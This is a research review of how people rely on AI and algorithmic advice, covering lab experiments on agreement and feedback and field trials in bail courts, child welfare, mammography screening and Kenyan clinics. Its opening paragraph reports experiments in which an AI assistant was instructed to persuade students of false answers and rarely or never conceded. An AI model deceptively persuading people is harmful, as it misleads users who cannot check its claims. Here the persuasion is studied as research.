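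The experiments without feedback have limits. The students all came from one university, earned nothing for right answers and had only five short conversations. The researchers had also told the assistant to persuade them of false answers. An ordinary chatbot makes mistakes unintentionally and is rarely wrong every time, so its errors may be easier or harder to notice. Some of the false answers were hard to defend, and GPT-4.5 occasionally admitted that the student was right. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations, so newer models may give people fewer clues. But every group in the GPT-5 experiment got feedback, so it can't show how well people would cope without any.

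### Agreement as a sign of accuracy

Predictive models usually give people an answer without an argument to judge. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people in that situation judge a model by how often it agrees with them. They showed 301 participants profiles from real speed-dating events and asked them to predict whether one person would want to see the other again. After answering, participants saw the model's prediction and could change their own. They never learned the real outcome.

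In a pilot study, most people had given the same answer for each of the first 20 profiles and felt sure of it. The researchers set the model's predictions to match the majority's answers on 40%, 70% or all of these profiles, depending on the group. They kept the model's accuracy at 70% in every group by having it disagree with the majority equally often when the majority was right and when the majority was wrong. All three groups then saw the same predictions for ten more profiles, chosen because people tended to feel unsure about them.

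People whose model had agreed with them most often were more likely to follow it on the last ten profiles than those whose model had agreed least often. The effect was moderate, about half a standard deviation in how often they switched to the model's answer. They followed it more whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate, although all three models were equally accurate.

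In a second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 profiles (50% or 80%) before they saw the last ten. They relied more on the more accurate model, and how often it had agreed with them no longer made a clear difference. If anything, people relied on the 80% model slightly less when it had agreed with them more. That may have been chance, but it would also be sensible. If a model is right 80% of the time and agrees with someone on only half of the cases, that person is probably right only about half of the time and needs the help. Someone who agrees with it on 80% of cases is probably doing very well alone. (Both conclusions assume that the person's errors are independent of the model's.)

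A third experiment tested whether people's reliance on the model depends on how sure they feel when they agree or disagree with it. Confident disagreements made people rely on the model less if they had also felt sure in most of the cases where they agreed with it, but made no clear difference if they had felt unsure in most of those cases. Lu and Yin worry that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore ignore a useful warning sign. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers had to leave out 94 of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

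### When agreement is informative

Whether agreement is a good clue depends mainly on how accurate the person is. The formula for two judges with independent errors, used earlier to estimate accuracy from expert opinions, shows how often a person would agree with a good system and a poor one on yes-or-no questions:

| Person's accuracy | Agreement with a system that is right 90% of the time | Agreement with a system that is right 60% of the time |
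|---|---|---|
| 45% | 46% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 51% |
| 80% | 74% | 56% |
| 95% | 86% | 59% |

Someone who is right half of the time agrees with every system half of the time, so they learn nothing from agreement however many cases they see. Someone who is right 80% of the time can learn from it, but slowly. Over 20 cases, they should expect to agree with the better system about 15 times and the worse one about 11 times, but there is still roughly a one in seven chance that they will agree with the worse system at least as often as with the better one. Someone who is right 45% of the time will, in the long run, agree more often with the worse system.

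This explains much of what happened to the students who got no feedback. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student was confidently right about two and confidently wrong about two. Every assistant agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. An assistant that was always right therefore agreed with its student as often as one that was always wrong, and students could tell which kind they had only from the assistant's arguments.

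The researchers created that pattern, but the students would not have done much better with a random selection of these questions. Across the experiments, people were wrong 45% of the time when they were at least 90% confident. With 55% accuracy, they would agree 54% of the time with a system that is 90% accurate and 51% of the time with one that is 60% accurate. They would have needed a very large number of questions to notice the difference.

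Jones and colleagues describe two earlier studies which found that people can learn without feedback how good a human adviser is. In the first, by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people estimated the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution in 1787, and an adviser gave a year and a range. Someone who knows only that the signing happened in the late 18th century can tell that 1450 is a terrible answer and 1778 is a good one. They can also tell that an adviser who gives a range of 900 years does not know the answer. When the adviser only chooses between two options, people have much less to judge the adviser by.

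In the other study, by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), people came to trust advisers who agreed with them confidently. This strategy works well if the answers both agree on are mostly right. The students discussing physics with GPT-4.5 could not benefit from it, because half of their confident answers on the first four questions were wrong. The three studies' results are therefore compatible, since people can learn about an adviser without feedback if they already know enough to recognise some of the right answers.

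An experienced radiologist probably does know enough, at least for obvious nodules. But agreement on obvious nodules mostly shows that the system can handle those, and the doctor wants help with the difficult ones. The formula also assumes that the doctor and the system make errors independently, but a system that learned from radiologists may make some of the same errors as the doctor. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, people most trusted the model that agreed with the majority on every profile, which therefore made all of the majority's errors.

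People do not always follow an algorithm more when it has agreed with them more. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. They made an algorithm agree with each person on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The amount of agreement made little difference to how often people followed the algorithm later. However, when people got no feedback, more agreement made them more confident in their predictions.

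People were right about only 45% of those hard cases, so agreeing with the algorithm gave them no reason to rely on it more or to feel more confident. Agreement may also have had so little effect here because people had read that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated. Lu and Yin's second experiment suggests that people pay less attention to agreement once they have better information.

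### Giving up on "I don't know"

Someone who does not know an answer can also decline to give one. A doctor who admits being unsure about a nodule, for example, may order another test. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people become much less willing to decline when they can get an answer from an AI system.

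In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write that they did not know. Some could also consult an AI tool based on the model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that this model almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In another, where the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, they declined 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it. A third also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with AI, while the share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. So the AI's answers must have replaced some right answers that people would have given without it.

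Money helped a little. The researchers paid some people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. With these payments, people who could consult the AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same rules. These averages imply that people with AI lost about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

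Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. This does not quite follow, because the participants did not know the tool was unreliable. When the researchers tried the questions on three stronger models, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect a right answer, and if the AI had been right most of the time, answering more questions would have been an improvement. The experiments had no group with a mostly accurate AI, so they can't show whether people are more willing to say "I don't know" when the AI is bad than when it is good.

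People had little information for judging the answers. Step 3.5 Flash gave an answer whether or not that answer was likely to be right, and people who did not remember the uniform could not tell from the answer that it was wrong. A doctor in the same position might skip a test that would have revealed the mistake.

### What feedback changes

The effects of feedback depend on how good the system is and how much people already rely on it. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) tested feedback in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, using an AI system that was more accurate than most people. In two experiments, 1,511 people estimated the chance that speed-dating couples would want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing the system's. Some learned the outcome after each couple.

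People who got feedback moved their estimates further towards the AI's, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Showing people which factors had influenced the AI had a smaller and less reliable effect. Feedback improved accuracy modestly. Among people who weren't shown these factors, the AI's advice reduced errors by 18.5% with feedback and 14.6% without it. The overall benefit of feedback was statistically clear in only one of the two experiments.

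People also reacted strongly to individual cases. If following the AI had just made their estimate worse, they followed it less in the next couple of cases. One bad result is weak evidence against a system that is better on average, so this reaction probably made their estimates somewhat less accurate.

Feedback instead reduced reliance in the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. Among people whose algorithm had mostly disagreed with them, those who got feedback later matched its predictions 66% of the time, compared with 76% for those who got none. The algorithm was right only about 66% of the time, so people who got feedback saw it make many errors.

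Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found that feedback can even cancel out the benefit of having an algorithm. In 2019 they asked 1,156 people to predict whether defendants would break the terms of their release and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default. Participants either worked alone or saw an algorithm's risk score presented in one of five ways. Four of these reliably improved predictions compared with working alone, but the fifth, in which people learned the outcome after each case, did not.

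A likely reason is that single outcomes are misleading when chance plays a large part. Someone who sees a defendant rated low-risk fail to appear may start to distrust a good score. The physics questions in the experiments by Jones and colleagues had definite answers, so feedback on each question revealed much more about the adviser.

### Practice cases and spot checks

A hospital can't give its doctors immediate feedback on new patients, but it can let them practise on past patients whose diagnoses are known. The practice has to resemble the real work. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people use an AI system that was right 80% of the time to help them judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Between two sets of ten reviews, 177 of the 234 participants practised on eight others. They looked for mistakes in the AI's advice and explanations, and learned after each review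 whether the advice had been right.

The practice did not help. Accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and people still underestimated the AI, thinking it had been right on about six reviews out of ten when it had been right on eight. The researchers had made the AI wrong on half of the practice reviews to encourage critical thinking, so people may have learned to distrust it too much. They may also have been tired, because the session lasted 51 minutes on average. The other 57 participants judged the same eight practice reviews without learning the answers, and their results did not change in a clearly different way.

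Practice could also teach people how accurate they are, which they need to know to interpret agreement with the system. Lu and Yin suggest having people decide past cases alone, then telling them how they did. A doctor who turns out to be right about 95% of solid nodules and 55% of hazy ones would know to treat disagreement as a sign of system error only when the nodule is solid. If the training also improves the doctor's judgment, as the workshops on lung nodules did for novices, agreement becomes more informative.

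For current patients, a hospital could confirm the diagnosis in a random sample of cases and report the results to its doctors. Even a small sample can expose a very poor system. In ten random cases, a system that is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least eight right, while one that is right 60% of the time has a 17% chance. Without confirmed diagnoses, a doctor who is right 80% of the time would have to compare about 37 of the system's answers with their own to tell the two systems apart equally well. A doctor who was only guessing could not tell them apart this way, however many answers they compared.

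Smaller differences take much longer to detect. It would take about 240 confirmed cases to tell a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. A single doctor is unlikely to see that many, so the hospital would have to pool the results and tell everyone the system's overall accuracy. People in Lu and Yin's second experiment received this kind of summary. After that, how often the model had agreed with them no longer clearly affected how much they relied on it. But those who learned that it was 80% accurate still thought it more competent if it had agreed with them more often.

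## Can reliance be tested in real work, where the truth comes late or only for some cases?

A researcher who tests doctors on old scans knows which nodules were cancer. In a working court or clinic, the researcher usually knows no more about the truth than the people making the decisions. Sometimes the truth is learned years later. In other cases it is never learned, because the decision changed the outcome or prevented anyone from observing it.

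People at work also rarely write down what they would have decided without the AI system, so it is hard to tell whether its advice changed their minds. Guerdan and colleagues add that laboratory studies tend to use simpler tasks, such as predicting house prices, in which no earlier human decision has affected the answer.

Researchers have found several ways around these problems, but only some of them measure reliance itself:

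| Setting | How researchers dealt with the missing answers | What they could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bail hearings in Wisconsin | Showed judges the advice in a random half of cases | How far the advice moved decisions, and whether decisions improved |
| Child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania | Studied a software fault that produced wrong scores | Whether staff went along with wrong scores less often |
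| Breast screening in Sweden | Waited for missed cancers to appear | How good screening with AI was, but not reliance |
| Clinics in Kenya | Asked physicians to review patient records | How good the recorded decisions were, and reliance only indirectly |

### Showing advice at random

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return to court (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

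Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order as cases arrived, so whether the judge received the PSA was practically random.

Randomisation helps with selective labels, as an invented example shows. Suppose a court divides 2,000 defendants at random into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees an AI system's advice for only one group:

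| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended | 80 | 70 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 600 | 570 |
| Detained | 320 | 360 |

Nobody knows how many people in either group would reoffend if released. But because the groups are random, the two numbers should be about equal. With advice, 10 fewer released people reoffended, so the judge must have detained about 10 more of the people who would have done so. Similarly, 30 fewer people went free and stayed out of trouble, so the judge must have detained about 30 more people needlessly. In general:

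*increase in needless detentions = harmless releases without advice − harmless releases with advice*

The researcher still can't tell how many of the 320 people detained without advice would have reoffended. That number is needed to calculate the judge's error rate, but not how much the advice changed it. Here the advice prevented 10 new offences and caused 30 needless detentions, so it was worth having only if a new offence is more than three times as bad as a needless detention.

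*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general form of this argument, which requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so nobody should tell defendants what the tool recommended. The advice in one case must also not affect decisions in others, which is less certain. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn which factors it uses and apply them in the rest, which would make the two groups look too similar. The researchers analysed only each person's first arrest, which helps with repeat defendants but not with this kind of learning, though they cite some evidence that earlier cases did not affect later ones.

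### What happened in Dane County

Imai and colleagues' counts for the first 1,891 people can go straight into the same calculation:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the PSA, judges set cash bail for slightly more of the people who would have committed a new crime on a signature bond (1.1 percentage points) and for slightly fewer of those who would not (0.7 points). Overall, the error rate was 1.7 points lower, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA did not improve decisions. A safer conclusion is that the trial found no clear improvement, since a moderate benefit or a moderate harm would also fit the data.

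The trial provides a better measure of reliance. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they had not seen it and in 75.5% when they had. On balance, the advice therefore changed about one decision in 18. Without it, judges disagreed with the PSA in about 30% of cases, so the advice reduced disagreement by just under a fifth.

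These changes went in both directions, so a researcher who looked only at the overall cash bail rate would have missed them and concluded that judges ignored the tool. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, judges set it 43% of the time when they didn't see the recommendation and 52% when they did. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the share of cases in which judges granted one rose from 85% to 89% when they saw the recommendation.

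Unlike a two-answer experiment, the comparison can't show which individual decisions changed. It also doesn't show whether the judges followed the right advice. When Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the PSA's two recommendations separately, they found no clear sign that seeing the advice made judges better at overriding it correctly.

They also asked what would happen if the court always followed the PSA. No group in the trial did this, and when the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released on the bond. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results for the PSA. It would have set needless cash bail more often than judges did. But judges were clearly preferable only if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. Many people would consider the crime worse, and for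 them the comparison is inconclusive.

### When the decision makes little difference

These calculations treat cash bail as the correct decision for anyone who would commit a crime if released on a signature bond. That makes sense if cash bail prevents the crime, but some people pay it and go free, and others may commit a crime whatever the judge decides.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for Dane County. Judges again moved towards the advice. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

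Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones in this county. They also estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even perfect predictions could hardly have reduced crime, because the choice between bond and bail changed so few people's behavior. Crime rates alone would then be a poor test of how judges used the tool.

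Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, try to take this into account in a newer trial of the PSA with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. Judges there were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. When the tool recommended release without bail, judges ordered it in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had.

The researchers divide people into those who would commit a crime only without bail, only with bail, in both cases, or in neither. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without bail, so randomising the advice is no longer enough. The researchers also have to assume that they know everything that influenced the judges' decisions. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the judges decided from written files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the same files. The assumption would still fail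 if, for example, a judge had found something in an online search that the records missed.

Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depended on how bad one considers a new crime, cash bail itself and the regret of imposing bail needlessly. The advice made judges more lenient, so it generally looked better the more weight the researchers gave to the harm of bail. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

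### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Researchers could not ethically give child-protection staff wrong risk scores on purpose, but a software fault once caused staff to see some. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) studied the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, staff have had a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the tool marks the report as a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to reject it.

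Because of the fault, the software sometimes wrongly read information about a family as zero. The researchers could later calculate what most of the scores should have been and compare them with the scores staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The analysis covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the law required staff to investigate.

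Staff did not always follow the scores, and they could partly tell which ones were wrong. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. The difference was larger when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

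Investigators' later findings suggest that staff had good reason to override the low scores. Among the investigated reports in the same range, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. This only partly confirms the staff's judgment, since nobody knows what investigators would have found in the reports that staff rejected.

These results are evidence of discrimination, because staff treated wrong scores differently from right ones. But a "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the correct data. It isn't necessarily a wrong prediction about the child, and a correctly calculated score can still be a badly wrong prediction. The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because staff could still see the correct family history in another database. A doctor looking at the same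 scan as an AI system has no such separate source to check when the system misreads it.

Staff may not have noticed the errors in the scores. If they had ignored the tool and judged every family from the call and the records, they would also have investigated more of the reports whose scores were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff did use the tool, because after it was introduced they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory label, up from 58%. But staff investigated such reports about as often when the displayed score was far too low, so the displayed score may not explain the whole increase.

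The staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people who start the job with the tool may not develop the same ability to make them without it.

### Waiting for missed cancers

The Swedish MASAI trial obtained the missing answers by waiting for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared breast screening with and without AI. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas.

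The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Women can develop symptoms whatever their AI score, so interval cancers can reveal mistakes among those with low AI scores.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. ReachMD gives the ratio of the two rates as 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

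The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The ratio of 0.88 could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction in later diagnoses that ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* attributes to AI.

The other results are more clearly favourable. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and epocrates reports that specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

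Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding more cancers raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only about 0.2 fewer women had interval cancers. Many of the additional cancers would presumably have gone unnoticed until the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one screening earlier can still be valuable, and the European paper describes the benefit as genuine because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

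Interval cancers are also an imperfect label for a radiologist's mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with such cancers. The radiologists found visible signs in only 37 cases (31%). If the share is similar in Sweden, careful reading could have caught only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI.

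MASAI tests whether a screening programme can rely on a low AI score enough to do without a second reader. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt the procedure, this is arguably more useful to know than how far individual radiologists relied on the software, which the trial does not measure. Nobody recorded what the radiologists would have concluded without the software's marks, and the two groups also differed in how many radiologists read each mammogram. The same results could come from radiologists who used the marks wisely or from radiologists who followed nearly all of them.

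The software may also be out of date by the time the truth is known. MASAI used version 1.7 of the system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version would probably do at least as well in the same procedure, but the trial did not test it.

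### Reviewing records in Kenyan clinics

Expert reviewers can judge decisions much sooner. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics that Penda Health runs in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. About half of the 106 clinicians had AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

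Independent physicians then reviewed records from both groups. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

These figures imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. Most of those errors can't have done lasting damage, since only 4.3% of these patients said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better. With AI the figure was 3.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. An unnecessary antibiotic can still be bad care even if the patient recovers. But reviewers can establish from the record only that a decision departed from good practice as they understand it, not whether the diagnosis was correct or a different treatment would have helped.

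Reviewers also see only what the clinician wrote down. The largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32%. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record, so some may have asked better questions while others just kept better records of what they were already asking. Reviewers would find it hard to tell which had happened.

Reviewers may also favor the same answers as the tool. When Korom and colleagues had language models review the visits, the models' ratings showed a larger benefit than the physicians' did, with GPT-4.1 counting 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. One plausible reason is that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o come from the same company and favor similar answers, in which case GPT-4.1 would rate clinicians higher for following GPT-4o's advice even when it was wrong. The physicians' ratings are therefore better evidence, though several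 of the researchers work for OpenAI or Penda, so an independent replication would help.

The study offers indirect evidence about reliance. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They may have learned from earlier alerts to give better care, or learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so the results reflect that encouragement as well as the software.

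An audit of an earlier version came closer to measuring reliance directly. For 100 random cases, Penda's quality team compared the record before the clinician asked for AI feedback, the feedback itself and the final record. This is much like a laboratory study that asks for an answer before and after the advice, but with real patients and no researcher interrupting the visit. The team rated 85 of the AI responses as good or outstanding and none as harmful, but noted many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice. This suggests under-reliance, though the team itself judged which advice was correct. The audit could not show whether clinicians would have followed harmful advice, because the team found none in the sample.
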